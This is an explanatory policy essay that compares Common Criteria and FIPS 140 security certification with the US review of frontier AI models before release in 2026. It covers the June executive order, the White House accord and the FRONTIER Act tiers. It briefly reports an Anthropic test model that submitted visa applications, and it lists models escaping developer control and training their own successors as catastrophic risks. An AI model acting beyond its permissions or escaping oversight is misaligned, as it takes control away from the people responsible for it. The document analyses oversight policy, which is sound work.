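# What security product certification teaches about mandatory pre-release review of AI models

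## How security products are certified

In security certification, an outside laboratory examines a product, such as a firewall or an encryption chip, against written requirements, and a government body issues a certificate based on the laboratory's findings. Two such regimes have shaped what governments buy for more than twenty years. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), applies to almost any IT product with security functions. FIPS 140, a US standard under which the United States and Canada jointly issue certificates, applies only to the part of a product that does its encryption. In 2026 the United States and other countries are building pre-release reviews of AI models, and these two regimes are a precedent for them.

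Security products are certified because buyers usually can't judge them on their own. An office that buys a firewall rarely sees the source code, and few offices employ anyone who could evaluate it. Using the product doesn't help much, because security failures tend to be invisible in normal use. For example, an encryption routine that chooses its keys badly will encrypt and decrypt files exactly as a good one does. The vendor knows more but has an interest in making the sale, so the buyer relies on someone else who has examined the product and written down what they found.

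What the buyer gets in return is narrower than the word "certified" suggests. Somebody checked one version of the product, set up in one way, against one list of requirements, and found that it met them. The American scheme prints these limits on the document itself. In NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2024) for a family of firewalls, the certificate covers only "the specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration", and the government adds that it neither endorses the product nor gives any warranty. (NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, is the US scheme, meaning the national body that oversees laboratories and issues certificates.)

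### One firewall through the Common Criteria

The firewalls come from Palo Alto Networks and run its PAN-OS 11.1 software. A firewall is a device on the edge of a trusted network that monitors and filters traffic according to a set of rules, roughly as defined in *PP-Module for Stateful Traffic Filter Firewalls* (2026) by ND iTC, the committee that writes the shared requirements for network equipment.

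The vendor first writes a document called the Security Target, which identifies the part of the product under evaluation and the security claims the vendor wants the laboratory to check. Palo Alto Networks' *PAN OS 11.1 Security Target* (2024) covers a range of hardware models and a virtual machine version. Its claims are concrete enough to test. The firewall locks out a user after a set number of failed logins. It records security events and can send them to an outside log server. It verifies software updates before installing them, and it applies its traffic rules in order, acting on the first one that matches.

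If vendors picked their own claims, certificates would be hard to compare, so a Protection Profile sets shared requirements for one category of product. According to ND iTC (2025), the network device profile was written by a committee with members from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities. Palo Alto's firewalls had to meet that profile, three modules covering traffic filtering, virtual private networks and intrusion prevention, and a package for SSH, a protocol for remote administration. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which drew on interviews with 18 practitioners, reports that the US scheme accepts an evaluation only if the product claims strict conformance with an approved profile.

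The vendor then hires a laboratory and pays its fee. Palo Alto chose Leidos, a US contractor with an accredited laboratory in Columbia, Maryland. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the vendor assembles evidence that the product meets its Security Target, and the laboratory checks that evidence against the claims before doing its own testing and search for vulnerabilities. For the firewall, the evaluators worked from published lists of activities that accompany the profile and its modules, so that laboratories evaluating rival firewalls should do much the same things. NIAP's *Validation Report* (2024) lists ten people on the Leidos team.

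It also names five validators from the Aerospace Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who worked on behalf of the scheme. They monitored the evaluation, gave technical guidance and reviewed what the laboratory produced, especially its test report. They examined Leidos's work more than the firewall itself, and on that basis judged the findings accurate and the conclusions justified. NIAP issued the certificate on 19 September 2024. Certified products go on the scheme's public list of compliant products, where American agencies look when they want to buy one.

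According to NIAP's report, an administrator has to switch the firewall into a special mode called FIPS-CC to match the evaluated configuration (the exact version and settings that the certificate covers). An agency that buys the certified firewall but leaves this mode off is running an uncertified configuration.

The last step is recognition abroad. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a certificate from one member country counts in the others, so Palo Alto does not have to repeat the process in Germany or Japan. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 of the 36 as issuing certificates and 18 as only accepting them.

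Recognition applies only up to a certain Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL. The levels run from 1 to 7 and grade how thoroughly a product was evaluated. At EAL2 an informal description of the design is enough, while at EAL7 the vendor must supply a formal, mathematical specification. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) caution in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* that a higher level does not mean a more secure product, because products at different levels may claim quite different security features. The higher level indicates the safer product only when the features are the same. The certificate for Palo Alto's firewall lists no EAL, which is normal in the United States and Canada. It gives the assurance level as "PP Compliant", meaning that the firewall met its Protection Profile.

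European schemes still use the levels, so the limit on recognition affects their certificates. Members have to recognise a certificate in full only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a profile that an international committee has developed under the arrangement. Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, any other certificate at EAL3 or above counts as EAL2 in other member countries. The Dutch scheme, for instance, certified Fortinet's FortiOS 7.0.7 firewall software at EAL4+ in August 2023 (the plus sign marks extra requirements beyond the level). Unless that certificate also claims conformance to one of the international profiles, other members need only treat the software as an EAL2 product. Governments have thus agreed to trust each other's laboratories for routine evaluations, but each can decide for itself whether to accept deeper ones.

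### One encryption module through FIPS 140

FIPS 140 covers a smaller object, the cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware that performs a product's encryption, inside a boundary that the vendor defines. Apple's module is a software library called corecrypto, and it was among the first to be certified under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022), a post by a company that runs a testing laboratory, lists four certificates, all for corecrypto version 11.1. Two cover Intel processors and two cover Apple's own chips. In each pair, one certificate is for the library as ordinary programs use it and the other is for the copy inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One version of one library thus received four certificates, which illustrates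 how narrowly each certificate applies.

A module goes through three checks. The first tests its algorithms, the mathematical procedures for encrypting, signing and so on. The tester feeds the implementation set inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers. Vendors sometimes advertise the resulting algorithm certificates as if they were enough. *Validated Modules*, from the US standards agency NIST, tells buyers that an approved algorithm with its own certificate does not meet FIPS 140 until the whole module has passed.

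The second check is a test of the module by an independent laboratory, which the vendor pays. The same US programme that accredits Leidos for firewalls accredits these laboratories. Testers examine what surrounds the algorithms. They check whether the module keeps its keys inside its boundary and erases them properly, who may operate it, and whether it tests itself at start-up and does not run if a test fails.

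Third, the laboratory sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government staff review every submission. *Modules In Process*, a page from sec-certs, an academic project that tracks certificates, shows a count of 198 modules at this stage on 10 September 2026. The vendors of 16 of them had chosen to keep their names off the public list. A module that passes gets a numbered certificate and a place on the active list for five years. The CMVP has been granting two-year interim certificates for some older submissions.

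The certificate also gives a security level, from 1 to 4. An ordinary software library can reach Level 1, the lowest. At Level 2, the module must show evidence of tampering, for example through a broken seal, and operators must log in at least under a role such as administrator. A Level 3 module must detect attempts to break it open and respond, typically by wiping its keys, and each operator must prove their individual identity. Level 4 adds protection against attacks through the environment, such as abnormal voltage or temperature. Most buyers don't need Level 4. *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, by the security vendor SecureW2, gives Level 3 as the usual threshold even for the private keys of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites.

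These levels are easy to confuse with EALs, but an EAL grades the scrutiny a product received, while a FIPS 140 level grades the protection the module itself must provide. A higher FIPS 140 level therefore means stronger required protection, at least for tampering and access.

Buyers can also misread a FIPS certificate because the module it covers is usually one component of a larger product. A vendor may build a validated module into, say, a backup system and label the system "FIPS 140-3 Inside". NIST says this gives no assurance that the system uses the module correctly, or that it uses the module at all for the functions that matter. "Compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard. "Validated" means that a laboratory has tested the module and that the module has a certificate number. NIST advises buyers to ask for the number in a signed letter and look it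 up.

### How the certificates become compulsory

No general law in the United States stops a company from selling an uncertified firewall or an unvalidated encryption library. Companies are instead compelled to certify their products through government purchasing. Federal agencies must protect their information, and under the federal information security statutes, any agency that uses encryption to do so must follow FIPS 140. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST's overview of the scheme, states that unvalidated cryptography provides "no protection to the information or data". For compliance purposes, an agency using it has left its files in plain text, however good the encryption is.

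The Common Criteria rule is narrower and applies to national-security systems, which handle classified information or military and intelligence work. Since July 2002, a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, has directed the agencies that run these systems to buy commercial security products that have been evaluated, which today means evaluated under NIAP's programme. Civilian agencies that don't run such systems face no blanket requirement, though they may well ask for the certificate anyway.

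The requirement spreads from the agencies to companies that have never sold the government an encryption product. *FIPS 140-3*, by the security vendor Keyfactor, traces it through FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services that federal agencies use; CMMC, the cybersecurity certification for defence contractors; and the Defense Department's buying rules. Products on the department's list of those approved for its networks must, if they rely on encryption, have a FIPS certificate or, according to Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications*, proof that validation is in process. A small software company with one defence customer can therefore need a validated module.

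Private buyers and vendors who sell only to them are outside this system. According to Sun and colleagues, China and Russia have not joined the recognition arrangement, although China has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard and Russia uses it in a domestic scheme.

Britain helped write the Common Criteria but later stopped issuing certificates. In October 2019, its National Cyber Security Centre announced that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and cited limited demand from the British market and from developers. Britain still accepts other members' certificates. New Zealand made a similar move two years later. British vendors apparently lacked the incentive to seek certification that the national-security purchasing rule gives American vendors. Schemes of this kind therefore seem to depend on their largest customer, because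 vendors have little reason to pay for laboratory evaluation unless a big buyer insists on it.

### Origins and present size

The Common Criteria descends from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems from the early 1980s, when time-sharing had put users with different clearances on the same machine. Evaluations under it were notoriously slow. Canada wrote its own criteria, and several European governments produced a joint set called ITSEC, so a vendor selling in all these markets had to do the same work several times. In the 1990s the United States, Canada, Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands merged the three into the Common Criteria. FIPS 140-1 dates from 1994 and FIPS 140-2 from 2001. FIPS 140-3, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, took effect in September 2019, and testing against it began a year later. Under NIST's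 timetable, the remaining 140-2 certificates moved from the active list to the historical list after 21 September 2026. Certificates on the historical list can support existing systems but not new ones.

The certification ecosystem is small compared with the software industry. On 24 August 2026, sec-certs' *Data* listed 6,788 Common Criteria certificates issued since the late 1990s. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the testing laboratory jtsec, reports that schemes certified 382 products in 2024, down from 470 the year before. The international portal archives a certificate after five years unless the scheme extends it, so at that pace about 2,000 would be active at any one time. NIST reported over 1,000 active FIPS modules in April 2026, out of more than 5,000 since the programme began, but that was before the FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to lapse.

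Chips and smartcards, the kind in passports and bank cards, make up about a third of all Common Criteria certificates in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*. Network devices make up 14%, office printer-copiers 11%, and firewalls and similar products only 4%, about the same as operating systems. Smartcards account for many of the high grades. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that half of all active certificates were at EAL4 or above, and that 72% of those were for smartcards.

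France, the United States and the Netherlands issued 56% of the certificates in 2024, and a few laboratories did much of the testing. SGS Brightsight evaluated 81 products that year, the Applus+ group 43 and TÜV 42, together more than two-fifths of the total. (The figures come from jtsec, which belongs to Applus+.) Leidos, which tested the Palo Alto firewall, evaluated 11.

Governments built this certification system for firewalls, chips and encryption libraries. Reviewers of AI models would have to decide which parts of it suit a very different kind of product: the shared requirements, the outside laboratory that the vendor pays, the government check on the laboratory's work, the certificate for a single version, and the purchasing rule that leads vendors to seek certification.

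## How AI models are reviewed before release in late 2026

No federal law in the United States requires developers to let anyone examine an AI model before its release. Current review is based on an executive order of June 2026, a framework that the White House finished in August but did not publish, and pledges that six companies made in September. It is aimed at frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five laboratories that make them.

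The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. A May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but held back, objecting to "certain aspects" of the text. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

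### What the June order asks for

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process starts with a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it will count.

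The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored. A firewall vendor, by contrast, can read the Protection Profile and try the tests in-house before paying a laboratory. Secrecy has advantages, though, because a public test of hacking skill would give attackers ideas, and a developer that wanted to escape review could train a model to score just below the threshold. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

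For a covered model, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The order does not define "access", which could mean the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a version without the usual safety restrictions, or just the interface that customers will use. Testers can find out far more with some of these than with others. The order requires safeguards for the developer's secrets, including against insiders.

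The 30 days end with the model's release to "other trusted partners", which comes before general release. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Much of the review's purpose is therefore to give defenders a head start. But the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, so the total delay before general release could be well over a month.

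The review produces nothing like a certificate. The order provides for no pass mark, public report or list of reviewed models, and it doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It gives no agency new power to stop a release, and one clause rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also doesn't require federal agencies to buy only reviewed models, the kind of rule that leads firewall vendors to seek certificates. On paper, a developer can decline a government request to delay a release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up.

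The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. NIST has a consulting role, and the order gives none to outside laboratories.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework, and the administration finished it in early August. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details remained confidential even then. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had not yet released the document. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it. A new AI developer has no public text to consult, whereas the requirements of the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are published.

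*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the White House's vetting policy. They said it would cover the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but exempt open-source models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The exemption makes a difference only for open models above the order's capability threshold, since those below it would escape review anyway. The argument that open models are less capable than the best American products is therefore a weak defence of the exemption. Review before release matters most for an open model above the threshold, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A better argument for the exemption is that Chinese companies make many of the open models and are unlikely to send them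 to the NSA, so a rule covering open models would mostly burden American companies.

### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

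The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself has said that it changed the launch plan for a finished product because officials asked. The extra delay was short, 12 days from preview to clearance.

The evidence on why OpenAI agreed is weaker. The think tank argues that OpenAI had just watched what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have shared the government's worry or wanted to keep its goodwill. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which the administration sought to label a "supply chain risk". Outsiders can't tell how much the export controls were a response to the models' abilities and how much to that fight. The think tank concedes that the controls may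 have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Its more telling complaint is that, without published criteria, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or choose trusted partners for political reasons, and nobody would know. It calls on Congress to require disclosure and court review of any order that restricts a model.

The review looks voluntary in law but close to compulsory for the leading American companies. The export controls matter most because they came from a power outside the June order. Even if a developer cooperated with every step of the review, Commerce could still restrict its model.

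### The September accord and the outside auditors

In September the chief executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft, which is also developing frontier models, did not sign.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for following up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first steps. One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's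 restrictions). The President's science advisers will report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, a wider range of topics than the June order covers. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies against late notification and inadequate fixes, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

Under deadlines set on 3 December, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

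The auditors bring the American arrangement a little closer to security certification, where an outside laboratory examines the product, but they lack most of what makes a laboratory's findings useful to others. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published commitments also set no common list of things to check, so six auditors could examine six different things.

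Advocacy groups had raised a similar objection in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. The coalition asked Congress to require independent audits of models and to have the government, rather than the companies, set the safety standards.

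### Who would do the examining

The NSA handles the classified side of the reviews, and CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department, does the government's civilian testing. The Biden administration founded CAISSI as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it later took its present name.

The centre has no statute of its own, which limits how independent it can be. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write it into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the department that changed the centre's name and emphasis in 2025 can presumably do so again. That makes it hard for the centre to deliver an unwelcome finding about a company the administration favours, or a reassuring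 one about a company it doesn't.

The centre's capacity matters just as much. Commenting on a proposed federal framework with mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staff and tools allow, and that these would have to keep pace with every frontier release. With too few testers, either models would wait or the check would become a formality. Similar delays already occur under FIPS 140, where modules queue for government review.

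The institute also questions whether private assessors are needed. Building a private assessment industry takes time, and with only about five AI laboratories to watch, a government team could be faster and more independent. The case for private testing laboratories was stronger under the Common Criteria, whose schemes certify hundreds of products a year. But the institute's argument holds only if the government can hire enough people who understand frontier models, and the AI companies are competing for the same people.

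### Three bills in Congress

By early December, three bills proposed to replace the current arrangement with a statute. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Drafts from earlier in the year differed sharply on state laws. The June House draft would have suspended state regulation for three years, and a September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

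The bills differ most in the stage at which they require a check. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If the government refused approval, the developer could not legally release the model. The regulator's speed would also determine when developers could release models, so the bill depends heavily on adequate staffing, which the Institute for Security and Technology worries about.

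The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators on site could follow a model through training and internal use, whereas those who review it just before release see a nearly finished product. A known drawback is that resident inspectors can grow close to the people they inspect.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

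| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with it; register with Commerce |
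| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

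A Common Criteria laboratory never has to make a judgement like that, since it checks a product against a list of stated claims. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the methods largely to the assessors. Each applicant for a licence submits its own plan of benchmarks and procedures, subject to minimum requirements from Commerce. This lets methods change as fast as models do, but two organisations could reach different verdicts on the same company because they used different tests.

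The company hires its own assessor, and the bill tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. It forbids tying the annual auditor's fee to the result and bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives assessors a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. They have much less reason to fear lawsuits, because the bill protects them from suits over catastrophic harm except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

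The July text does not require approval before release. The assessor reports at least twice a year, and a developer can launch a model between reports. If the assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrective action and the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. Enforcement comes from a separate emergency power that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An assessor that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A suspension takes effect when the developer receives it and, by default, also covers modified versions of the model. The final order must state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it, which would partly address the complaint that the present system is secretive.

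Two features of the July text deserve more scrutiny than the emergency power. The regulator, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but would have no stated power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law, and the regulator could not bring them back. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement, so a political official could overrule technical staff in either direction.

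Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), it makes the federal rules a minimum standard for the states and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that autonomously trains more powerful successors.

Other proposals overlap with these. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell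 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

These bills are unlikely to pass in their present form, if only because they lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight of AI companies among the investigations that incoming committee chairs have promised. The president can still veto any bill Congress passes.

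### Compulsory rules in the states and in China

American states have moved faster than Congress, mostly by regulating developers rather than approving each model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so.

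California has chosen an approach close to the FRONTIER Act's. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of 1 January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling covered audits. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that neither law contains a kill switch, which was part of a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. In November, however, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at the laboratories.

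Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of shaping public opinion. The measures mainly concern what the service tells its users, including on politics. They don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use, which is a concern behind the FRONTIER Act.

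## What gets tested and what is left out

Any review has to define its scope. China's measures, for example, exclude internal use. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor defines the scope in the Security Target, and the laboratory examines what falls inside it. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory trusts without checking. An insecure product can therefore pass an honest evaluation if its weak part is outside the scope.

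Patel (2026) sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes. Eight concern the evaluation itself, and the ninth concerns changes to the product afterwards. Patel draws on experience testing network and server products at a NIAP-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and on published Security Targets, certification reports and scheme rulings. This is one evaluator's view from one laboratory, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs.

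### Where vendors draw the line

Some vendors draw the evaluation boundary too wide. If it includes a software library that another company wrote, the vendor has to supply design documents and test access for code it doesn't control, and the evaluation stalls until somebody redraws the boundary. This mistake wastes the vendor's time and money but doesn't mislead the buyer.

An evaluation boundary that is too narrow is misleading, because the certificate then excludes parts of the product that customers rely on. The vendor can also keep a function in the product but assign responsibility for it elsewhere. For example, a Security Target can state that the customer's own directory server handles logins, which makes the login check an assumption that nobody tests. Each such assignment may be reasonable, since a firewall vendor can't answer for a customer's directory server, but enough of them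 leave little to evaluate.

Patel attributes most bad boundaries to how companies work. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, while consultants look for the smallest claim that will pass. Schemes sometimes object to a boundary, and one vendor's revision history from the Canadian scheme records that it expanded the boundary in response. But a vendor could still hide a weak component without lying, by leaving it out of the boundary, stating the exclusion in the Security Target, and counting on buyers not to read that far.

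### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

A Security Target also specifies the kinds of user and attacker the product must handle, and those assumptions can make a certificate as meaningless as leaving out a component can. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002 after spending three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft officials called the evaluation more robust than the older American and European ones that Windows NT had passed.

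Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, thought the Windows certificate confirmed the opposite of what Microsoft wanted it to. Microsoft had used a shared set of requirements, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Shapiro points out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the profile's writers assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. They stated that the profile was not meant for determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people and did not fully address malicious software developers or administrators.

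Shapiro put this in plain English, saying that users should not connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail on it, or install software from developers they don't completely trust. Few offices that bought Windows 2000 followed these restrictions.

Shapiro argued that an EAL means nothing until the buyer knows which requirements the laboratory checked. If a customer needs software that always paints the screen black, a vendor could still get an EAL4 certificate for software that reliably paints it red.

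In the mailing-list post *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) answered a reader who objected that the same profile describes an environment with "a moderate level of risk to the assets". Shapiro called the word "moderate" unfortunate. In Shapiro's view, people in the Common Criteria community had slightly inflated what each level achieved because they worried that buyers would think real assurance impossibly hard. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied to the original essay that people often overstate what an EAL is supposed to tell them about a product's security. This defends the standard but concedes that buyers were misreading the certificates.

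Shapiro's essay goes too far in stating that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The standard of the time required evaluators to study the design and part of the source code, and to run their own tests. The complaint that the profile Microsoft met was undemanding still holds, but Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix systems and Linux would have done no better against it.

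### The encrypted drives that opened without a password

In December 2009 the German security-testing firm SySS reported that it could open several brands of encrypted USB drive without knowing the password. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reports that at least three of the models were certified under FIPS 140-2. The drives encrypted their contents with 256-bit AES, a standard algorithm, and SySS got in without breaking the encryption.

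According to a news article quoted in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), the weakness was in the Windows program that asked for the password. After a successful login, the program sent the drive the same string of characters, whatever the password was, and every drive of this type accepted that string. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the running program so that it sent the string no matter what the user typed. Anyone who found a lost drive and had the tool could read everything on it.

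NIST first said that the fault appeared to lie in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had certified. When Route Fifty published its report, the agency was considering changes to the certification process but had not revoked the certificates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Verbatim, one of the vendors, likewise said the problem did not affect the device hardware. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software patches, and Kingston recalled its drives.

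NIST was technically right. SanDisk's certified module consisted of a controller chip and a small memory chip, according to sec-certs' *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller*, and did not include the Windows program. But Level 2 requires operators to log in, and login was the function that failed. The public listing in sec-certs' *Kingston S2 CM* describes Kingston's module as providing user authentication "independent of the host software and hardware", but the drive depended on the host software to authenticate users. The Kingston and SanDisk listings show the same hardware part number and share two firmware versions, so the two companies were apparently selling the same controller, which would explain why competing brands had the same flaw.

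Schneier, a security expert, blamed a wider misunderstanding of what certification shows. He said Level 2 means only that a product uses good algorithms and has some protection against tampering, but marketing departments encourage customers to equate it with security. A Kingston product manager, for example, had recommended the certified drive for confidential documents "with the utmost confidence that the data is secure" (press release in SecurityInfoWatch, *Kingston Technology DataTraveler BlackBox USB Flash Drive Receives FIPS 140-2 Certification*).

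The SanDisk drive had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and the documents from it show how the flaw got through. The scheme for Australia and New Zealand certified the drive at EAL2+ in September 2009, a little over three months before the story broke. *SanDisk Cruzer Enterprise FIPS edition Security Target* (Leiwo and Hendrie, 2009) states that the drive itself checks the password. The drive receives what the user typed, hashes it (turns it into a fixed-length code), and compares the result with a stored hash. If the two match, it enters a logged-in state and decrypts files on request. The document excludes the password dialogue programs from the evaluated product, although SanDisk shipped them on the drive and users ran them to log in.

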